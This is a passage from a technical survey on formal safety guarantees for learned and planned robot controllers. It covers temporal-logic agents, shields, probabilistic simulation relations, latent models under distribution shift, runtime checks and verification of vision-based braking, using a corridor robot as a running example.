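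The test system was also easy. Its next state is the current state plus a fixed linear function of two inputs, so without disturbances a robot in ten dimensions can move only within a plane. To save time, the planner considered only 25 families in each cell, chosen with the help of a network that imitates demonstrations of the task.

Finer grids take much longer to compute, even for small systems. Both steps together took about half a minute with 1,000 cells and 100 families, and an hour with 4,096 cells and 900 families. In a related test with added random noise, Sun and Shoukry found that finer grids raised the success rate over 50 random starting states, which is consistent with the theorem.

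Another test used patrols of two to four rooms, with networks trained in an empty workspace. Longer patrols did not affect the time needed to build the table, but they slowed the selection because they required more steps. The formulas cover a fixed number of steps, so a completed patrol does not prove that the robot can keep patrolling forever.

These computing times matter because the computations run after the planner receives the task. A new map or formula requires a new selection, and new dynamics also require a new transition table. Sun and Shoukry write that the additional computations "weaken the notion of 'generalization to unseen tasks.'"

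### Agents that follow new formulas without a model

Other researchers train a single agent to follow formulas it did not encounter in training. Such an agent needs no transition table or model of the dynamics, but there is no proof that it will satisfy the formula.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) translates a formula into a Büchi automaton, which can also represent tasks that go on forever. It then searches the automaton for ways to satisfy the formula and writes each as a sequence of steps. Each step lists what the agent must reach next and what it must avoid until then. For "reach blue, then green, and never touch yellow", the agent must first reach blue while avoiding yellow, then reach green while avoiding yellow.

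During training, the agent receives random sequences of this kind. It earns a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for reaching something it should avoid. The sequences get longer as the agent improves. At test time, the agent estimates which of the sequences for the new formula it is most likely to complete quickly and follows that one.

Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on 16 complex formulas in three simulated environments. One is a 7-by-7 grid of letters, and another is a continuous space where a robot detects coloured regions with range sensors. Both environments randomize the positions of the letters or regions, so the layout and the formula can both be new. DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, depending on the formula.

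The theorem in Jackermeier and Abate's paper applies to the policy that would earn the highest possible reward under a special form of discounting, not to the network that training produces. They also trained with ordinary discounting, which favours faster completion even if the probability of success is slightly lower.

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, found that DeepLTL performs worse on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Their method, GenZ-LTL, gives the agent only the current step of the sequence, so the agent's input does not depend on the formula's length. It also leaves colours out of the agent's observations, because once the current step is fixed, the agent only needs to know which regions to reach and which to avoid. This requires the same kind of sensor for every colour.

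GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a constraint instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. It learns to estimate the worst violation that could follow from each state, and trains the agent to keep this estimate within the safe range. If the agent cannot complete a step within a time limit, it tries another way to satisfy the formula.

Guo and colleagues compared five agents on the coloured regions. The first two columns of results below are averages over four complex tasks that end, with 500 runs per task. A violation means the agent broke the formula irreparably, and the remaining runs ended before the agent had finished. The last column gives the range over three tasks that never end, in runs ten times as long as in training.

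| Agent | Success | Violation | Violation on tasks without an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 1% | 3–7% |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 3% | 13–39% |
| GCRL-LTL | 70% | 9% | 14–40% |
| RAD-embeddings | 70% | 0% | Not tested |
| LTL2Action | 12% | 17% | Not tested |

The averages hide some differences. On one of the four finite-horizon tasks, DeepLTL violated the formula in 12% of runs. RAD-embeddings was safe but often failed to finish. All the agents did worse when Guo and colleagues enlarged the regions or added more of them.

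The last column matters most for safety. An agent that must avoid a region forever has more chances to fail the longer it runs, so a violation rate that is low in short runs can be high in long ones. If an agent completes 500 runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still be about 0.6%, and that figure applies only to conditions like those in the test.

An agent that considers only the current step of a task can make later steps impossible. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to achieve a and then b. It may achieve a by entering a room that locks behind it, and can then no longer achieve b. The agent developed in the paper therefore takes later steps into account while it works on the current one. It also receives each step as a short logical formula. For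 example, "a and not c" replaces a list of four combinations of a, b, c and d. The paper reports that this agent significantly outperforms earlier ones on a wide range of tasks.

*Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Kan, 2026) presents LOTUS, which trains a network to turn formulas into numerical descriptions that guide an agent. To stabilize this network, LOTUS uses a bisimulation metric, which measures how much two states differ in their rewards and in the distributions of their next states. On unseen robot manipulation tasks, LOTUS achieved a 15% to 45% higher success rate than earlier methods. The accompanying theory concerns the descriptions. A good description helps the agent learn but does not guarantee that the agent will satisfy the formula.

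Most of these agents rely on a correct labelling function. If the function fails to label an obstacle, the agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still hit it. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) identifies only one earlier method that generalizes to new tasks without such a function. Sun and Shoukry's planner also depends on correct labels, which it gets from the map.

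### Shields

A shield, which replaces a learned agent's unsafe inputs, can restore part of the guarantee that the agent lacks. For the requirement to stay in the corridor, the half-metre table gives this shield:

| Cell | Inputs the shield allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1 |
| 2, 3 | 0, +1 |
| 4–17 | −1, 0, +1 |
| 18, 19 | 0, −1 |
| 20 | −1 |

Every input the shield allows leads to a cell where the shield again allows at least one input. As long as the feedback refinement relation holds, a robot that uses this shield therefore stays in the corridor, whatever its goal and however poorly it was trained. The agent can be a network of any size because the proof does not depend on the network.

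The proof does not guarantee that the robot reaches its destination. Suppose a pallet blocks cells 10–13 and the engineer recomputes the shield for the new map. An agent trained to drive to the right still proposes +1 in every cell. The shield blocks this input in cells 7, 8 and 9, so the robot stays near the pallet without touching it. Even in a room with a way round the pallet, the agent might keep trying the blocked route forever. Shields built from strategy templates can avoid this because they also enforce goals.

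Sun and Shoukry mention several other ways to find safe inputs. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis computes the states from which the robot can still avoid a violation. GenZ-LTL learns an approximation of this calculation, which may explain why it has few violations but not none. A barrier certificate is a function whose value separates safe states from unsafe ones, and the controller must keep that value from crossing a threshold. A shield can also use model predictive control to check that the robot could still reach a known safe set after applying the proposed input.

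Sun and Shoukry object that such methods can require heavy computation, work only with certain kinds of controller, or depend on assumptions about the system. Their own planner also depends on assumptions about the system. On ice, the half-metre table omits moves the robot can make, so a shield based on it may allow an input that takes the robot out of the corridor.

A shield is also as conservative as its model. The search on the half-metre table failed for the stretch between 3.0 and 4.5 metres, so that table cannot provide a shield there, although a learned agent that knows its exact position could still stay within the stretch.

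## Probabilistic guarantees under distribution shift

A shield based on the corridor table works for a badly trained agent because the table covers every cell, including cells the agent rarely entered in training. A guarantee computed from training data may not cover every cell. Whether it still holds on a new task depends on what has changed and on whether it bounds the worst case or an average.

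In a state-distribution shift, the agent visits states at different frequencies than in training, for example because the goal has moved to the other end of the corridor, but the dynamics stay the same. In a dynamics shift, the same state and input lead to outcomes that did not occur in the model, as can happen on ice.

The feedback refinement relation behind the corridor table holds at every pair of related states, so it does not depend on how often the robot visits each state. A state-distribution shift therefore cannot break a worst-case relation like this one, but a dynamics shift can. Either shift can break a guarantee that averages over training data, because the average depends on which states the robot visited and what happened there.

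### Relations between probabilities

The corridor table assumes that the disturbance never exceeds 0.2 metres. Wind and wheel slip seldom have such a firm limit, so engineers often describe them with probability distributions. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a system in which each pair of state and input has a probability distribution over next states.

Probabilistic bisimulation is the exact relation for probabilistic systems. For a finite system with a fixed controller, it sorts the states into groups. Two states in the same group must have the same label and the same probability of moving into each group. This is strict, since two states are separated if one moves into a given group with probability 0.90 and the other with probability 0.88.

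*Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) defines relations that allow for small differences between the model and the concrete system, infinitely many states, and inputs that a controller has yet to choose. The definition uses couplings, which are joint distributions over the next states of the model and the concrete system that preserve the correct probabilities for each.

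Suppose the model predicts that a robot in the hall will enter room 1 with probability 0.90 and room 2 with probability 0.10, while the real probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The best coupling puts the modeled and real robots both in room 1 with probability 0.88 and both in room 2 with probability 0.10. They end up in different rooms with the remaining probability of 0.02.

A set R of pairs of states is an (ε, δ)-approximate probabilistic simulation relation if it meets three conditions:

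1. The outputs of paired states are at most ε apart.
2. For every pair in R and every model input, the interface function gives a concrete input for which some coupling keeps the next states in R with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Some coupling of the starting states also produces a pair in R with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the hall, δ is 0.02. If ε and δ are both 0, the relation is exact, and any controller for the model has a counterpart for the concrete system that produces every output sequence with the same probability. If R also meets the conditions when the two systems are swapped, it is a probabilistic bisimulation. Because δ limits the error at every pair in R and for every model input, these relations hold under a shift in the state distribution to the same extent as the corridor table.

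### How δ adds up

At each step, the two systems may leave R with probability up to δ. Haesaert and colleagues prove that if the model satisfies the specification with a margin of ε with probability p, the concrete system satisfies it over N steps with a probability of at least

p − 1 + (1 − δ)^(N+1).

The extra factor accounts for the starting state. The table shows what remains when p is 1.

| Steps | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.0001 | δ = 0.00001 |
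|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | Below 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

Engineers often use the simpler bound p − Nδ, where p is the model's probability of success and N is the number of steps. With p = 1 and δ = 0.001, this bound also gives 0.9 after 100 steps, but it falls to 0 after 1,000. If p is only 0.6, the exact formula gives no guarantee after 1,000 steps either. Sun and Shoukry's bound HZΔ, like Nδ, grows in proportion to the number of steps.

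The bound can be very pessimistic, because it counts every departure from R as a failure. If the disturbance in the corridor follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 centimetres, it exceeds 20 centimetres in about one step in a thousand. Haesaert and colleagues show that cutting off such rare values gives a model with ε = 0 and δ equal to their probability, here about 0.001. The corridor table covers this model, so the guaranteed probability of staying in the corridor for 1,000 steps is only about 0.37. But the controller that moves right below 5 metres and left otherwise can leave the corridor only if a disturbance exceeds 1 metre, which is more than 16 standard deviations, so the true probability of staying inside is almost exactly 1.

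Haesaert and colleagues tested their relation on a simulated office with two heated zones. The concrete model includes random disturbances and a varying outdoor temperature, which the abstraction leaves out. The controller had to bring both zones to between 20.5 and 21 degrees and keep them there. A larger ε allows a smaller δ, and they chose ε = 0.16 degrees and δ = 0.073. The abstract controller therefore had to aim for a range only 0.18 degrees wide.

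In a simulation of 200 steps, the systems left the relation 4 times, while δ allows an average of about 15. Each time, the controller reset the abstract state and continued. The result is encouraging, but the guaranteed probability of staying in the relation for all 200 steps is 0.927²⁰¹, which is less than one in a million. Even over 10 steps, it is only 0.43.

*Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (2017) reduces this loss by including δ in the search for a controller. It defines a δ-robust probability of success, which allows for the possible error at each step of dynamic programming. A robot that is certain to finish within 20 steps then loses at most 20δ, even if its deadline is 1,000 steps away. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) also allows for ε and covers tasks with no deadline,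 provided a finite run is enough to complete them. It also computes an upper bound on the probability of success, so the engineer can see how much of the gap comes from the approximation.

"Stay in the corridor forever" is not such a task. No method could guarantee it under a normally distributed disturbance, because at every step there is a tiny chance that the disturbance will push the robot out.

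### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Using cells causes another problem, because the probability of reaching a neighbouring cell depends on where the robot is within its current cell. Sun and Shoukry calculate the probability from the centre of each cell and bound the error separately. An interval Markov decision process instead stores lower and upper bounds on each transition probability that hold for every position in the cell.

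Suppose all disturbances between −0.2 and +0.2 metres are equally likely. From cell 7, which runs from 3.0 to 3.5 metres, the input +1 gives these intervals:

| Next cell | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

To find a controller, the computer searches for the inputs with the highest probability of success against an adversary, who can pick any probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. The adversary can pick 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, although no real position in cell 7 can lead to both cell 8 and cell 10. Interval models therefore have their own spurious behaviour, which smaller cells reduce.

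Like the table, the intervals remain valid when the state distribution shifts, but a change in the dynamics can invalidate them more easily. Suppose a steady draught pushes the robot 0.2 metres to the right at every step. The corridor table is still correct, since it allows that disturbance at any time. But from 3.4 metres the robot now lands in cell 10 every time, while the interval gives that transition a probability of at most one half. A more informative model makes more assumptions, so a new environment can violate them in more ways.

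The simplest way to get intervals from data is to count outcomes. If the robot tries +1 from cell 7 in 1,000 independent trials and reaches cell 9 in 950 of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that the true probability is within about 0.05 of 0.95. That probability applies only to the distribution of starting positions used in the trials. If every trial started between 3.2 and 3.3 metres, the robot would always reach cell 9, but from 3.0 metres it would do so half the time. A new task may bring the robot into the cell from the other side, so intervals based on counts alone are vulnerable to a state-distribution shift. If the disturbance is the same everywhere, measuring it and calculating the probabilities for every position in the cell avoids this problem.

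Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, start from neural networks that predict the system's next state, with one network for each input. The real next state is the prediction plus normally distributed noise. To build the intervals, their method does the following for each cell and input:

1. It finds one linear function that is never above the network's output in the cell and another that is never below it. Together they give a region that contains every prediction from the cell.
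2. It changes coordinates so that the noise is independent and equally large in each direction, and encloses the region in a box.
3. For each possible next cell, it takes the point of the box nearest to that cell's centre for the upper bound and the farthest point for the lower bound.

The last step works because, with normally distributed noise, the next state is most likely to land in a cell when the prediction is close to the cell's centre. The computer can therefore evaluate a formula at a few points instead of searching the whole box. After computing a controller, it splits the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty and repeats the process.

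In one test, a car with three state variables had to overtake an obstacle. The computation took 36 minutes and produced about 10,000 cells, roughly a fifth as many as in a uniform grid of the smallest cells. A system with five state variables, whose networks each had five hidden layers of 100 neurons, took about two hours and produced about 15,000 cells. For a large part of the state space, the resulting bounds showed that the controller would almost always succeed or almost always fail.

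These bounds apply to the neural model with the assumed noise. If the networks mispredict the real system, the real probabilities can lie outside the intervals even when the environment has not changed. An engineer would have to add a bound on the prediction error, such as a gap function.

### Learned latent models

When an agent observes camera images or a crowded map, dividing its states into a grid is impractical. Two neural networks can instead learn a finite abstraction. One learns to assign each observation to one of finitely many latent states, and the other learns the transitions between those states.

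*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni et al., 2025) measures the quality of such an abstraction by its transition loss L. For a given state and input, the error is the largest difference between the predicted and real probabilities of landing in any set of latent states. L averages this error over the states and inputs that occur when the trained controller runs. If L is 0, the model and the environment almost surely give the same probability of success from every state the controller visits.

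For larger L, they use a discounted probability of success, in which arriving after k steps counts as γᵏ for some γ just below 1. The model's prediction of this value is wrong by at most γL/(1 − γ), averaged over the states visited. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 99L.

A bound on the average error allows large errors in rarely visited places. For example, an average error of 0.001 is compatible with an error of 1, the largest possible, in a region that the agent visits 0.1% of the time. Suppose the corridor robot trained with its goal on the right and spent one step in a thousand in cells 2–5. The latent model could be completely wrong there without exceeding that average. If the new goal is to reach and stay in those cells, the robot spends nearly all its time where the model is wrong. The floor has not changed and the bound on the training average still holds, but it is useless for the new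 task.

The same arithmetic appears inside the guarantee of Delgrange and colleagues. To get from the average to the starting states, they have to divide by the fraction of time the agent spends restarting. This is the same as multiplying by the average length of an episode, and the bound becomes

L × (average episode length)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 50 steps, even L = 0.001 gives a bound of 5. The value never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative.

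### Staying close to the training policy

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) shows how planning can make the problem worse. In its example, an agent almost always takes a route that leads to a modest reward. A second route leads to a region with only negative rewards, but the agent visits it so seldom that errors there barely affect the average loss. The learned model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 in that region, so the best plan under the model is to go straight there. Because a planner looks for the highest predicted value, it favors untested regions where the model greatly overestimates value.

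Their remedy is to limit how much the new policy, the rule that gives the probability of each input, can differ from the training policy. The bound applies to a new policy only if that policy makes no input more than 1/γ times as likely as it was in training. With γ = 0.99, if the agent chose an input 50% of the time in training, it can choose that input at most 50.5% of the time under the new policy. A policy that makes the agent turn round to reach a goal at the other end of a corridor far exceeds this limit.

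The agent can still change its behaviour in many small updates, collecting fresh data after each one. With two inputs to choose from, raising the probability of one from 1% to 90% would take more than 500 updates. The method therefore helps an agent learn safely in an environment where it can keep practising, but it cannot certify a sudden switch to an unseen task.

*Deep SPI* gives another example, this time about the latent states themselves. An agent in a maze reaches one of two branches that end in similar-looking cells. Moving right from either cell earns the same small reward. Moving up earns a large reward in the upper branch and a large penalty in the lower one. As long as the agent always moves right, the two cells have the same value, so a learned encoder may merge them. If it does, no good controller for the new behaviour exists on the merged state.

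Alternating simulation avoids this mistake because it considers every input of the model, whether or not an earlier controller used it. In the maze experiment, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm merged the cells and earned about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them apart and earned about 8. However, DeepSPI's training rule discourages large policy changes without preventing them, so it satisfies the theorem's condition only approximately.

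### Learned policies for rooms, with a planner on top

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues use latent models to divide a long task into short ones. They assume a map shows which rooms are connected, but the dynamics inside each room are unknown and available only through a simulator. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy for leaving a room in each direction while avoiding moving adversaries. A planner then chooses which policy to use in each room.

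The planner works on a small MDP. Each state records the room the agent is in and the door through which it entered, because a policy may be safe from one door and dangerous from another. The probability of a transition is the discounted value that the latent model predicts for the chosen policy. Multiplying these values along a route gives the correct discount for the whole route. If the agent takes three steps in one room and three in the next, the discount is γ³ × γ³ = γ⁶. The size of the planning problem depends on the map, not on the number of states inside the rooms.

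Combining the policies causes a state-distribution shift. In training, the agent may start anywhere in a room, but in a longer journey it enters through a particular door. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the guarantees still carry over if training covers every state that the combined controller keeps visiting. The bound then adds a loss for errors in the predicted entry positions and multiplies the rooms' transition losses by a constant K. K can be large even with this coverage, because if the new journey makes a state 1,000 times as frequent as in training, errors there count 1,000 times as much.

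In *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, an earlier version of the work, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues explain that the policies can be reused when the map loses connections, when it gains rooms similar to the old ones, or when the goal changes. In each case, the engineer computes a new planner.

They tested reuse in a grid world and in the video game Doom, where the agent sees only images and a few measurements such as its speed and health. The policies and latent models stayed the same throughout. The predicted and measured values in the table are discounted with γ = 0.99, so slower journeys have lower values.

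| Environment | Rooms | Adversaries | Life points | Reached the goal | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 | 11 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid | 9 | 11 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid | 25 | 23 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 25 | 23 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 49 | 47 | 7 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | 8 | – | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
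| Doom | 8 | 14 | – | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | 20 | – | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The predictions for Doom are close to the measurements. In the grid world, the model predicted much faster journeys than were measured. In the second row, for example, a success rate of 70% and a value of 0.010 imply that successful journeys took roughly 400 steps. Adding adversaries to the same eight Doom rooms also shifts the dynamics, since the rooms no longer behave as they did in training. The theorem does not cover this change, so the accurate predictions there are only experimental evidence.

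The guarantees do not support the predictions in either environment. The reported upper bounds on L range from 0.32 to 0.78. At γ = 0.99, even the smallest gives a bound of at least 32 on an error that cannot exceed 1. The bounds are this loose partly because Delgrange and colleagues estimate L by subtracting from 1 the average probability that the model assigned to what happened. If an adversary turns left or right at random and the model correctly predicts 50% for each, the true loss is 0, but the estimate is 0.5. The earlier paper calls its bounds "currently quite conservative".

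*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* also combines neural policies for parts of a task, but it certifies each one with a reach-avoid supermartingale, a function of the state whose average value must fall at every step until the agent reaches its target. This condition holds at each state rather than on average over the states visited, so it still holds when the state distribution shifts. However, Delgrange and colleagues point out that the method requires the transition probabilities in advance.

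### Measuring how far the dynamics have moved

An engineer who knows the new dynamics can bound the effect of the shift by comparing them directly with the old ones. Suppose the transition probabilities for every state and input differ by at most η, measured in the same way as the transition loss. The discounted value of any fixed controller then changes by at most γη/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, this bound is about 0.1, the same as the loss from δ = 0.001 over 100 steps.

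Bisimulation metrics, like the one in LOTUS, make finer comparisons. Two states with similar rewards can be close even if they lead to different states, as long as those states behave alike. *BIFROST* (2026) credits Pablo Castro and Doina Precup with using such distances to transfer policies between different MDPs. According to the same paper, *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the idea to any pair of MDPs and gives tighter bounds on the loss from transfer. It also proves a triangle inequality, so an engineer can bound the distance from a simulator to a robot by adding the distances from each to an intermediate model.

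Earlier metrics between MDPs assume direct access to the state. *BIFROST* works with observations such as images and trains its latent space on paired data from both environments. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the distance between learned descriptions of two tasks to bound the value lost when a policy moves from one to the other. All these comparisons need data or a model from the new environment, so an engineer can use them to decide whether to keep an old controller only after someone has explored that environment.

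### Planning for a set of distributions

The engineer can instead prepare for many possible dynamics. An ambiguity set contains every distribution the disturbance might have, and distributionally robust synthesis is the search for a controller that succeeds with high probability under all of them. Laurenti and Lahijanian, who built the interval models with Adams, have worked on combining ambiguity sets with finite abstractions, together with Ibon Gracia and other colleagues.

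A common choice is a Wasserstein ball, which contains all distributions that can be obtained from an estimated distribution by moving probability an average distance of at most θ. Suppose the robot is at 3.4 metres and uses +1, with all disturbances up to 0.2 metres equally likely. It has a 25% chance of landing in cell 10, which begins at 4.5 metres. If θ is 1 centimetre, an adversary can raise this chance to about 47% by shifting outcomes that fall just short of 4.5 metres into the cell. A controller designed to avoid cell 10 must plan for the 47% chance.

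The guarantee covers a known amount of dynamics shift. It covers a steady push of 5 centimetres if θ is at least 5 centimetres. If ice makes all disturbances up to 1 metre equally likely, θ must be at least 40 centimetres. With a θ that large, a controller can usually be guaranteed to complete very few tasks.

The main question is therefore how to choose θ. With more samples of the disturbance, an engineer can use a smaller ball and still be confident that it contains the distribution that produced the samples. But a ball sized this way accounts only for estimation error. If the floor may change after the measurements, the engineer has to add an allowance for the change, and can't determine its size from data on the old floor, however much there is.

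### New environments from the same distribution

Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues use PAC-Bayes theory to bound a robot's average failure rate in new environments, such as floor plans that resemble the ones it trained on. They assume that the training and new environments are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution.

Before training, the engineer chooses a distribution P₀ over controllers. Training replaces it with another distribution P, and the robot draws a controller from P for each environment. Let F be the average failure rate of these controllers in N training environments. A standard PAC-Bayes bound states that, with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of training environments, the average failure rate in new environments is at most

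F + √((KL + ln(2√N/α))/(2N)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved P from P₀. A controller that memorizes the training environments requires a large KL divergence, which weakens the bound.

If F is 5%, KL is 5 and α is 0.01, the bound is about 30% for 100 training environments, 13% for 1,000 and 8% for 10,000. Unlike the latent-model bounds, it doesn't grow with the length of a run, because each training environment counts as a single success or failure. It also doesn't matter which states the robot visits, since the engineer measures the controllers that will be used.

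The guarantee is an average, however, so the robot may fail every time in a rare kind of building and still meet the bound. If some kinds of building become up to three times as common, the bound rises from 13% to about 40%. There is no bound for a kind of building that never occurs in the original distribution.

### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

Each of these guarantees depends on assumptions that a robot can partly check as it moves. The corridor robot knows its old position x, its input u and its new position x′, so it can calculate the disturbance x′ − x − u after every step. If the disturbance exceeds 0.2 metres in either direction, the model is wrong. On ice, with all disturbances up to 1 metre in either direction equally likely, 80% of steps exceed this limit, so the chance that the robot fails to detect the change in three steps is below 1%.

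A monitor can also warn before a guarantee fails. The half-metre table tolerates disturbances of up to 0.5 metres, so if the floor wears gradually, an alarm at 0.2 metres leaves time to act. If the change is sudden, the alarm comes after the first step that exceeds the 0.5-metre limit. The robot then needs a fallback that works under weaker assumptions, and it must still be in a state from which the fallback is safe.

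This works in the corridor. Under the controller for cells 16–19, a first step on ice may carry the robot out of its goal, but never out of the corridor. After the alarm, the robot can switch to moving right when its position is below 5 metres and left when it is at 5 metres or above, which is safe on ice.

Assumptions about probabilities take longer to check, because a single unlikely outcome doesn't show that they are wrong. The interval for moving from cell 7 to cell 10 has an upper limit of 0.5. If the interval is right, the probability that a robot moves to cell 10 on ten consecutive visits to cell 7 is at most 1 in 1,024, but a robot on its way to a distant goal may pass through cell 7 only once. In the heated office, the controller already checks at every step whether the two systems are still in the relation. If they left it 30 times in 200 steps, about twice the allowed average,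 that would be strong evidence that the dynamics had changed.

A latent model also needs a check on where the agent is, such as a monitor that raises an alarm when the agent enters a latent state that was rare in training. This check fails if the encoder assigns an unfamiliar scene to a familiar latent state, which can happen because the encoder must assign every image to some latent state.

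## When no trusted model of the world exists

Every proof about the corridor compares the table with the equation x' = x + u + w, where w is between −0.2 and +0.2. Both are mathematical objects, so an engineer can check the comparison completely. The claim that the robot obeys this equation on the real floor is empirical, and only measurements can support it.

If the robot has a reliable position sensor, a few hundred test drives provide good evidence. If it sees through a camera, good evidence is harder to get because the model must also predict what the camera will show. For an agent that writes software or talks to people, nobody has an equation to test.

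### When a network names the cell

The theorem of Reissig and colleagues assumes that the quantizer never outputs a cell unrelated to the robot's position. On a robot with a camera, the quantizer is a neural network, which can be wrong. Suppose glare makes the network output cell 12 when the robot is at 0.7 metres. The controller that moves the robot left at positions of 5 metres or more then applies −1, and the robot leaves the corridor, even though the table is correct and the floor is normal.

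An engineer who can bound the network's error can include it in the table, as with any other sensor. The half-metre table already tolerates an error of 15 centimetres. If the error can reach 40 centimetres, the next reading under +1 may fall anywhere from the current cell to four cells further on, so the table must list five successors instead of three. Because one of them is the current cell, the table no longer guarantees that the robot makes progress, as with the 1-metre cells.

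*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses such a bound to derive a guarantee for the whole loop of perception, state estimation and control. Its guarantees are much tighter than those of older tools that propagate sets of states. However, the method assumes that the bound on perception error holds, and a network that was accurate on a million images may be wrong by several metres on the next.

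Deriving a bound requires a description of the images the camera can produce. Many verification methods let every pixel vary within a fixed range. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) argue in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that this misses the simple structure of many real effects. A slight tilt of the camera, for example, moves every edge in the picture and can turn black pixels white. A range wide enough to allow that would also allow images that no camera could take. Estornell and colleagues instead model the geometric change itself and compute which images can result from each state.

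### Emergency braking, cell by cell

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) study a car that must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another decides how hard to brake, 20 times a second. A grid of 10,000 cells covers starting distances up to 60 metres and starting speeds up to 30 metres per second.

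A surrogate network replaces the camera. It generates an image from a given state and a few extra inputs for whatever else can vary. In the surrogate that Akinwande and colleagues built, these inputs are physical quantities such as the lighting. The verifier bounds all the images the surrogate can generate from a cell, then all the braking commands those images can cause, then all the states the car can reach, and repeats this for up to 11.9 seconds of driving. A cell counts as verified if the car stops in time from every state in it under all conditions, and as falsified if any simulated run from it fails.

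| Surrogate and method | Similarity to the camera's images (1 = identical) | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older grayscale surrogate, earlier method | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Older grayscale surrogate, new method | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour surrogate, new method | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

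The falsified cells are weak evidence against the controller. At full braking, the car slows by 7.93 metres per second each second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. In nearly a third of the grid, no controller could stop the car in time. Almost all the unresolved cells in the last row are ones that Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed.

The only complete result is for the surrogate that resembles the camera less closely. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold for the surrogate, which has no formal link to the camera. The "camera" is itself a driving simulator, so extending the guarantees to a real car would take two unproved steps, from the surrogate to the simulator and from the simulator to the car.

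Accuracy also trades off against provability. The colour result uses a simple perception network whose distance estimates are off by 0.38 metres on average. A larger network is off by 0.17 metres, but in about 10 GPU-hours the verifier could certify only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 for the simple one. *VISION-SLS* (2026) describes the same trade-off across the field, where policies learned from images scale to complicated tasks but are hard to certify, while methods with guarantees mostly handle linear systems with few variables or treat estimation and control separately.

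The braking proof is less reusable for a new task than the corridor table. It covers one controller, so a new controller requires running the verifier again. The surrogate can be reused if the new task stays within the states and conditions it was trained on. Its inputs may cover different weather, but they don't cover a cyclist in place of the original obstacle.

### Error rates in a new environment

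Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, count perception errors instead of bounding them. In one example, a network estimates a car's position from images in the mountain car problem, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Peper and colleagues divide the car's positions and speeds into about 1,000 cells and record how often errors of each size occur in each cell. The counts give confidence intervals for an interval Markov decision process, from which a standard program computes a lower bound on the probability of success.

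To check whether this bound holds in a new environment, they collect data there. For each cell, they compute the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. If all the new rates do, the old abstraction covers the new environment and its guarantee carries over.

The paper's summary of the cells is more optimistic than that condition. It reports the median over all cells, since cells with little data would otherwise pull the result down. But half the cells can be worse than the median, and the car may have to pass through them. The method treats the cells as independent, so even if each had a 99% probability of lying within its intervals, the probability that all 1,000 did would be less than 1 in 20,000. A new goal also tends to take the car into cells with little data.

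The method also assumes that conditions such as lighting vary independently from one step to the next. If a network outputs the wrong cell for 1% of images at random, ten errors in a row almost never happen, but if a low sun causes the errors, all ten can happen on the same drive. The braking proof does not need this assumption because it covers every sequence of conditions within the allowed range.

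### Software and conversation

In principle, an engineer can always make a model correct by having it allow every outcome. A corridor table that lists every cell, and "outside", as a possible successor of every cell is correct on any floor. But no search of this table will find a controller guaranteed to keep the robot in the corridor. The difficulty in open settings is finding a model that is both correct and informative.

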